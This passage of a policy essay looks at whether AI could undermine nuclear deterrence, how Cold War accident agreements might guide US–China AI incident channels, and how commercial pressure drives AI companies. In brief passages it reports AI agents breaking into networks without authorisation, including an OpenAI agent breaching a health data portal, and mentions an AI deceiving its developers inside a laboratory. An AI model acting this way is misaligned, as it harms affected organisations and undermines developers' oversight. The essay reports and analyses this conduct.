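Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field, and its movement can leave a faint wake that radar satellites might detect. AI could combine these traces with sonar recordings and intercepted messages, then send underwater drones to follow whatever it found. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this would still be extremely hard. The search covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Navies can also jam the sensors or play recorded submarine sounds through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and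 China can keep their submarines in defended waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could hunt them.

Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But navies don't always respond quickly to new threats. From the 1960s to the 1980s the American navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to research by Austin Long and Brendan Green, the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

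Mobile launchers are easier targets for AI, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and AI could examine the rest. An attacker would not need to know each launcher's exact position, since warheads could cover a small area around it. But even without AI as good as the attacker's, defenders have cheap countermeasures. They can hang netting over roads, build decoys, and move launchers at night or under cloud. In a crisis, they could also shoot down satellites.

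### Blocking the order to launch

The American system for detecting an attack and sending nuclear orders has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten such systems, and the hardest to assess. He thinks it might delay a response, giving the attacker more time to find launchers and submarines. But hackers risk discovery if they stay inside a network for long, and they can't test their software on the real target.

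Fearon adds that a country can disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks much more thoroughly, and protect radio orders with printed tables of random codes. A network disabled by hackers would eventually recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run these systems, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most urgent problems.

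### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence matters most after a strike has destroyed most of the rival's weapons. In the earlier example, a strike that destroyed 95 percent of China's warheads left about 20 on intercontinental missiles. The United States has 44 interceptors for such missiles, and Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that each has a 55 percent chance of a hit. With two interceptors for each warhead, about four warheads would get through on average. With ten for each, the chance of stopping all 20 would be about 99 percent, assuming that misses were independent. That would take 200 interceptors, or 2,200 if each warhead travelled with ten decoys that the defence could not distinguish from warheads.

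An attacker could also try to hit missiles soon after launch, before they release decoys. Because it can't know where a launch will happen, it would have to spread interceptors in orbit around the whole planet. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, says that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Winter-Levy mentions that a system that might stop North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's, could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

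A country facing a good missile shield could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon and Winter-Levy both suggest that a desperate country could hide small bombs inside its enemy's territory, and Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

### Pimpale's window

Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in June 2026 that these obstacles are mostly a matter of cost. If a country with a large AI lead could automate most engineering and office work, which he imagines happening in the mid-2030s, it might build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster and more cheaply than its rival could build countermeasures. Better accuracy would also allow smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the death toll of a disarming strike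 from millions to tens of thousands and make a leader less reluctant to order one.

His example is a nuclear missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, building interceptors would become a winning strategy. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but the forecast in the same article is for a tenfold one, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. The side building interceptors would still spend more than its opponent if it needed several for each missile.

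Even a tenfold reduction in costs would be difficult. Pimpale looks at two rocket launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where production takes between 31 and 51 percent of spending. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. However, he notes that suppliers' prices include a lot of engineering too. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

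Surprise is also hard to combine with the missile defence the plan requires. In the longer version, Pimpale considers a peacetime attack the most feasible, because most launchers are then in garrison and few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes. But the plan needs about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and a rival that saw them going up would put more launchers on the road and more submarines at sea. He suggests disguising some weapons as ordinary satellites, but espionage could expose the disguise.

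Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build a disarming capability once it had a sufficient AI lead. Under the rule for converting leads into weapons, the current American lead of about seven months covers at most about 30 percent of a two-year project. He thinks the lead might widen as governments stop secrets from leaking between laboratories and better AI speeds up its own development.

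Advances in software could threaten deterrence faster than new hardware. Winter-Levy points out that a rival would see a fleet of new satellites, but might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing images it already had. If AI improved in months and the rival's forces took years to adapt, an attack could look possible for a time. Even then, he expects a government to need time to test the new system and change its plans.

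### Whose arsenal is at risk?

Most of this debate is about whether the United States could disarm China, but an American government that wants insurance has to consider whether China could disarm the United States. That looks less likely, because American submarines reach the open ocean directly from both coasts and China has few warheads to spare for patches of sea where a submarine might be. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that even if the United States won the race, it probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use it to improve its defences. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to the United States if it lost. The post's greater concern is Russia and the smaller nuclear powers, which have little AI of their own and could slowly lose influence even if nobody attacked them.

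One way to estimate q is to multiply two guesses. If the winner has a 15 percent chance of getting several years ahead, and such a lead has a 40 percent chance of being enough to disarm the loser, q is 6 percent. An estimate of 20 percent therefore looks high for the United States unless AI research speeds up very sharply. That figure is easier to defend for China, which has a smaller arsenal and weaker AI.

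### Averaging the two worlds

At q = 0.2, the average value of W is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. Substituting this into Roussel and colleagues' thresholds for two equal rivals shows how much the insurance argument changes.

| q | Average W | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Any C | C above 1.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.335 | Any C | C above 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | Any C | C above 2.65 |
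| 0.2 | 0.44 | C above 0.14 | C above 3.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | C above 0.68 | C above 5.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |

Mutual restraint is stable up to a q of about 12 percent, however mild the disaster would be. At 20 percent it is still stable for almost any disaster worth worrying about. But a moderate q makes a race harder to leave once it has begun, because a country has to fear disaster much more before it will stop alone.

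The average is the right number for a single choice if q is the same for both countries and unrelated to the risk of disaster. Neither condition is likely to hold. Suppose q is 0.05 for the United States and 0.3 for China. The United States would pause unilaterally if C were above 2.30, and China would pause in response if C were above 0.32. The safer country could therefore end the race by pausing first. Averaging the two values of q would hide this possibility.

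As Katzke and Futerman argue, AI that can defeat deterrence is probably also harder to control. In the model, if W and C are both 1 and the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.57 at a 15 percent risk of disaster, and holding back is worth 0.50. At a 40 percent risk, with the same gain in speed, racing would be worth only 0.16. Holding back becomes better once the risk passes about 19 percent, or about 47 percent if the rival is racing too. The insurance argument is therefore much stronger if the rival has already decided to race.

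### Cheaper insurance

A country could instead protect itself against losing. With q at 0.2, deterrence failure adds 0.14 to the average W, so racing, which raises the chance of winning by 20 points, brings an insurance benefit of 0.2 × 0.14, or 0.028. If the country holds back and halves q by hardening its nuclear forces, it still has a 60 percent chance of losing, but its average W falls by 0.07, a benefit of 0.6 × 0.07, or 0.042. On these numbers, hardening is the better insurance if it removes more than a third of q, whatever q is, because it helps whenever the country loses, while racing helps only when it turns a loss into a win. Hardening also adds no risk of losing control of AI. Racing would still bring the ordinary prize of 0.06, which is separate from its insurance benefit.

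Hardening can be slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated science, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than the defender could rebuild its forces. Decoys, better codes and more submarines on patrol take less time. Lalwani suggests starting now by searching nuclear systems thoroughly for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, and by bringing AI experts into nuclear policy. Some measures have their own dangers. Winter-Levy notes that launchers would have more accidents if they drove faster to avoid detection.

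A country could watch its rival's progress and race only if the danger grew, but this would help only if the warning came early enough. Delaney argues that China would probably notice an American intelligence explosion in its early stages, but also that predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than using spies to track its development. The United States would have the same difficulty with a secret Chinese programme.

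Staying a close second protects against the most dangerous case, in which the winner is years ahead. If a disarming capability takes at least two years to build, a country seven months behind has time to copy the AI and use it to improve its defences. Staying close is expensive because it requires good laboratories and plenty of chips, but the second-place country can stop for safety tests that a country determined to be first might skip. The plan fails if the leader suddenly widens its lead.

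In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) combine several of these ideas. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy, inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War, aims to avoid disaster and keep options open whoever reaches AGI first, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds the economic argument that a country that handles accidents and misuse well may gain more from AI in the long run.

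Rideout suits a world in which q is low or rises slowly. It would do less against a sudden breakthrough. Mueller also admits, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that protecting an AI industry is expensive and that an attacker can target whichever weak points remain. Still, many of the costs are financial rather than losses of safety.

### Does racing raise q?

A race to AGI could make deterrence more likely to fail, which is the danger the race is meant to insure against. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that as disarming strikes become more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume a greater risk of losing its arsenal. Faster AI development also leaves less time for countermeasures, because submarine construction and procurement don't speed up at the same rate.

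Suppose racing raises q, the chance that the loser cannot retaliate, from 0.2 to 0.3. A country that holds back has a 60 percent chance of losing, and so a 12 percent chance of losing and being unable to retaliate. If it races, its chance of losing falls to 40 percent, but the combined chance is still 12 percent, so racing provides no insurance. If the rival then speeds up too and pushes the chance of losing back to 60 percent, the combined chance rises to 18 percent.

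Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view of speed in her chapter of the RAND volume. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments can't tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Her argument depends heavily on openness, because a fast race between secret projects would leave each government guessing about a rival whose abilities were changing every month.

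A government acts on its own estimate of q, which may be far too high. If q is 0.05 but a government believes it is 0.5, the C at which it would stop racing alone rises from 2.30 to 5.41. Pimpale expects that before anyone finishes a system that could disarm a rival, governments will build more weapons, rely more on launching at the first warning, and threaten each other's satellites and chip industries.

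Russia has already reacted this way to missile defence. American interceptors could never have stopped its full arsenal, but Fearon writes that concern about them, and about the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences, seems to have contributed to the development of weapons like Poseidon. Talk of AI as a war-winning weapon could have a similar effect on China, which is why Lalwani advises governments to be careful about what they say they are racing for.

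## Test shared safety standards against Cold War accident agreements

A country can make an AI disaster less likely without leaving the race. Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed five agreements meant to stop accidents and misunderstandings from starting a nuclear war, and both kept improving their weapons throughout. If China and the United States could reach similar agreements on AI, they might raise the safety level, s, without either having to trust the other to slow down.

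### Five agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from Nikita Khrushchev. Eight months later the two governments signed a memorandum creating the hotline. Each had to keep its end working at all times and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The hotline carried text rather than voice, and operators tested it every hour, so either side would soon notice a failure. In the Six-Day War of 1967 the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. In one, Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate an Israeli attack on the USS Liberty. Soviet forces in the area could see the aircraft but had no other way of knowing why they were there.

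The Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971 required each side to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects. Each side also had to announce missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. Under Article 1, each promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", and nobody outside could check whether it did.

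There is little public record of the emergency clause being used. In October 1986, an explosion and fire crippled the Soviet missile submarine K-219 near Bermuda, and the next day Moscow told Washington that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The agreement may have prompted the message, but Moscow may also have sent it because American patrol aircraft could see the submarine.

American and Soviet warships harassed each other through much of the 1960s. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and required ships shadowing a foreign fleet to keep a safe distance. It also required three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger shipping or aircraft. Crews could see violations for themselves. Complaints went through naval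 attachés, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss them.

Sean Lynn-Jones reported in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) about 40 potentially dangerous incidents in the year to June 1983, compared with more than 100 a year in the late 1960s. Better US-Soviet relations might explain some of the early decline, but by 1983 relations were about as bad as they had been since the Cuban Missile Crisis. The agreement did not regulate how submerged submarines followed each other, one of the most secret things either navy did. American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993.

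In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange routine notices that didn't need a president's attention. The launch notification agreement of May 1988 required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice, through the centres, of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Each side's satellites could detect launches, so the other side would have noticed an unannounced one.

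Both agreements outlasted the Cold War. The centres carried more than 25,000 notices under New START, a later arms treaty. When Russia suspended that treaty in 2023, it said it would keep following the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it used the centres to warn Washington about 30 minutes before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the 1988 agreement did not cover a missile of that range.

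A notice helps only if it reaches the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

Two later agreements came closer to covering software. A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities barred each side's forces from interfering with the other's command networks in ways that could cause harm. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the use of their risk reduction centres to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used that channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interfering in the American election, and reportedly got a noncommittal reply. The older agreements had worked best on events that neither government wanted, but the election interference was deliberate.

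### Did they follow a scare or mutual vulnerability?

| Agreement | Scare beforehand | Nuclear balance |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Cuba, 8 months earlier | United States far ahead |
| Accident measures, September 1971 | American bombers with hydrogen bombs crashed in 1966 and 1968 | Rough parity |
| Incidents at sea, May 1972 | Collisions in 1967 | Rough parity |
| Risk reduction centres, September 1987 | False alarm and war scare in 1983 | Rough parity |
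| Launch notifications, May 1988 | None close | Rough parity |

One view is that rivals agree only when neither can escape the other's weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They contrast it with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

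The hotline doesn't fit this view well, because in 1963 the Soviet Union had perhaps a hundred intercontinental missiles and the United States had several times as many. A bad enough scare was enough to produce a communications link without parity. The more demanding promises came after parity, possibly because reporting an accident exposes a weakness, and a state that fears a disarming strike has more reason to hide its weaknesses. But only one of the five agreements predates parity, so the evidence is thin. The time between a scare and an agreement also varied, from eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to five years after the naval collisions of 1967.

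China and the United States meet both conditions today. Each can retaliate against the other, and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came about ten weeks before the two governments agreed on an incident channel. But Beijing could regard that attack as an American problem, since American software had attacked an American company, whereas the missiles in Cuba endangered both the United States and the Soviet Union.

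### Sharing the locks

The United States also had an interest in the safety of Soviet weapons. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in NATO in National Security Action Memorandum 160. These locks keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it. Soviet weapons later had comparable locks, but outsiders can't tell how much the speech contributed.

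Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American efforts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons safer. According to Hatz, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides matter most. A complex safeguard requires engineers from both countries to work together, which risks exposing secrets about each side's weapons. The idea of a code lock was simple enough to explain in a speech, but a working lock has to fit inside a particular warhead.

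Russian and American engineers worked together after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States supplied Russia with armoured blankets for warheads, safer railway wagons and accident-response equipment, and in 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange information on warhead safety. They were no longer enemies, and Russia badly needed the money. Even so, Russia restricted American access to its most sensitive sites.

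The United States refused to give China the same help. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the Clinton administration decided in the early 1990s not to share the locks with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did begin a more modest exchange in 1994, on subjects such as guarding nuclear material. It ended around 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

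Pakistan had the opposite worry. According to Sanger and Broad, Washington spent almost $100 million on securing Pakistan's arsenal after 2001, but Pakistani officials suspected that American-made parts inside their warheads could hide a "kill switch". China raised the same concern about AI hardware in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a back door. American lawmakers had already proposed building location tracking into exported chips. Beijing is therefore more likely to copy a published safety method than to install a safeguard built by an American company.

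### What is different about AI

Governments owned every nuclear weapon, so the officers who learned of an accident worked for the state that had promised to report it. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other, and probably hire technical staff. A government can't pass on a warning before the company understands what happened, and OpenAI took more than a week to understand an incident in July. If an open Chinese model caused an incident on a server in Brazil, the model's developer might never know.

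The two governments may also disagree about the risks. Hatz lists this as a difference from nuclear weapons, along with AI's speed of development and its many civilian uses. Moscow and Washington agreed that an accidental nuclear explosion would be a catastrophe, but officials who think losing control of AI is science fiction have less reason to report its early signs.

Safety know-how can also make a rival's AI more capable. Tasks that test whether a model can hack are also good material for training it to hack, and a technique that keeps an AI agent to its instructions for days makes it more useful as well as safer. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, however, adds nothing to what a model can do. Hatz reports that in a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), investing in safety can increase total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems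 sooner.

Whether a country should share safety methods anyway depends heavily on the size of the prize. Suppose, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, that two equal countries race, each would have a 15 percent risk of disaster if it won, and C is 1. The United States then gives China a method that cuts the risk from Chinese AI to 10 percent.

| | W = 1 | W = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| America's expected payoff before sharing | 0.275 | 0.573 |
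| After sharing, if China gets no faster | 0.300 | 0.615 |
| China's chance of winning at which sharing stops paying | 53% | 75% |

China's chance of winning starts at 50 percent. When the winner takes everything, the United States should keep the safety method to itself if sharing it would raise that chance by more than about 3 percentage points. If deterrence survives and W is 0.3, the United States can accept an increase of up to 25 points, because a safe Chinese win is no longer a disaster for it. China has the same reason to help the United States. The result depends on China becoming safer. If Chinese developers used the method to take new risks and their accident risk stayed at 15 percent, any gain in speed would only hurt the United States.

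The last difference is how much outsiders can see. Satellites detect a missile launch almost immediately, and a collision at sea has witnesses on both ships. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident of April 26, 1986 only on the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

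An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave traces there. VOA reports that Australia's government said an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal. But the victim often can't tell whether a break-in was an accident, a crime or an attack by a foreign state, and a quick explanation from the developer's government would help most in that case. Triolo thinks an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably trigger a notice.

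Other countries would see no sign of an AI system deceiving its developers inside a closed laboratory. American and Soviet negotiators could not see each other's nuclear safeguards either, so in Article 1 of the 1971 accident agreement they accepted a promise that neither side could check. Safety standards for AI could start with computer break-ins and other harm that crosses borders, because each side would learn of it from its own victims even if the other stayed silent. Rules about training and internal testing would require inspections, which none of the accident agreements included.

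### Washington and Beijing so far

China and the United States have had crisis channels for years, but they have often failed when needed. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, senior Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. China cancelled talks between military commanders and talks on maritime safety after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Six months later, its defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Some Chinese analysts argue that safety rules encourage American forces to operate close to China's coast, as seat belts might encourage fast driving. A country behind in AI could take a similar view of safety talks that leave the leading country free to keep advancing.

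American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round before President Biden left office. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government published the same commitment. Neither side can inspect the other's command system, but the promise is fairly believable because neither leader has a reason to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without him.

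The agreement of September 2026 covers more ground but still gives little detail on how its measures would work. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" and promises an exchange "by November". The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Neither text specifies which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, or which office will answer.

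The same American and Chinese officials have been handling AI and trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American voice on the dialogue since. This arrangement gives the dialogue access to both presidents, but it also puts safety talks next to tariffs and chip controls, so either side might hold back the safety talks to win something else. The American and Soviet navies had their own yearly meeting, which they kept up even in the early 1980s.

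Bessent gave the most detailed American account in a speech in New York on November 10. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Comparing testing methods is a sensible place to start, since it resembles McNaughton's speech more than the warhead exchanges. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

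It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of the two governments' new Board of Trade, held by video on November 13, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. No similar announcement of an AI Dialogue session has appeared. The presidents' own conversation may have counted as the promised exchange, but it seems unlikely to have covered testing methods in any depth.

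Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Such disputes don't have to end safety talks. In May 1972 the United States mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, which Soviet cargo ships were using, and about two weeks later the US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

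The clearest result from Shenzhen is an understanding on military AI, known mainly from Bessent's account. He told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

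Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. In the same interview he narrowed it to "major military actions" and then to launching a major operation. If a general ordered a battle and a drone picked its own targets during it, that would break the broadest version but comply with the narrowest. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

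## Account for commercial and prestige pressures

Private companies build nearly all the leading AI models. Nuclear weapons protect the United States from conquest even if it reaches AGI second, but they don't protect a company from losing customers to a better model.

W can therefore stay near 1 for a company after it has fallen to 0.3 for its government. A company may also count only part of the harm from a disaster, since other people would suffer most of it. Suppose, using invented values, that C is 10 for a government but its leading company behaves as if C were 1. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with equal rivals, the government would pause even if its rival raced, because 10 is above the threshold of 1.96. The company would race even if its competitor paused, because 1 is below its threshold of 1.59. Development could then stay fast after the government had decided that the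 strategic prize was small.

### Revenue and spending

Anthropic provides the best public evidence on commercial pressure, because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares on November 19. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). More than 1,900 customers had each paid it at least $1 million over the past year, nearly twice as many as in April (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*, 2026).

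A company is legally liable for false statements in a share prospectus, so prospectus figures are more reliable than those companies leak to reporters. Leaked figures are often "run rates", which extrapolate a recent month or quarter to a full year. Anthropic left its run rate blank in its October filing (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026).

The accounts show that demand for AI is growing, but not how many customers would leave if Anthropic fell to second place. Prices give a better idea. When AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with the American model it had caught up with, the American model cost about 45 times as much per task. Few customers will pay that much more for equal performance. If open models catch up within four to eight months, a company needs a better model about that often to keep charging high prices.

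Spending commitments add to the pressure. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Only $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could slow down for a year without running out of money, but not easily for five.

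These commitments give a company more reason to sell AI than to develop it, because a data centre can earn money by running last year's model. They become a reason to race when a competitor's newer model would take the company's customers. Google and Amazon profit from Anthropic's growth both by selling it computing power and through their stakes in it, each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

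### Shareholders and staff

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal, compared with the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June before its underwriters sold extra shares. New shareholders can't order Anthropic to go faster, because its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it harder to raise money and attract staff. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The extra cash makes that promise easier to keep, but the promise is vague because he didn't say what test result would make the company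 stop.

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, so a researcher who slows a release may lower her own pay and her colleagues'. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

Staff can also push for caution. Researchers who thought OpenAI was moving too fast left to found Anthropic, though this gave OpenAI another competitor. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic this year because of its reputation for safety and left in September. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

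### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

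Anthropic's main stated reason was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

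A player in a trust game reasons this way when it expects the others to race. The reasoning may be right, but if every company follows it, none will pause. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, as an insider points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic's explanation doesn't depend on China. Its closest competitors are American, so the same reasoning would apply if every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow.

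### Who gains from the race story

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed *When the chips are down*, an unpublished study of how technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China. Lu presented much of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer.

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training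 data.

Companies use the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to keep China behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay made the fullest case for racing, founded a hedge fund soon after publishing it. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

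A story can be true even if the people promoting it have a stake in it. *Transformer* has interests too, and the article discloses that the publication's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that Lu credits with shaping President Biden's chip controls. The study also can't show what Washington would have done without the lobbying.

Still, the idea of a race has already outlasted the original reason for it. Senior Biden officials worried that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is near, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called it "a distraction". They still talk of a race, but they now define winning as having the world run on American technology.

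Officials of both parties have reasons to keep describing AI as a race with China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing in which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

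### Sputnik, the missile gap and Apollo

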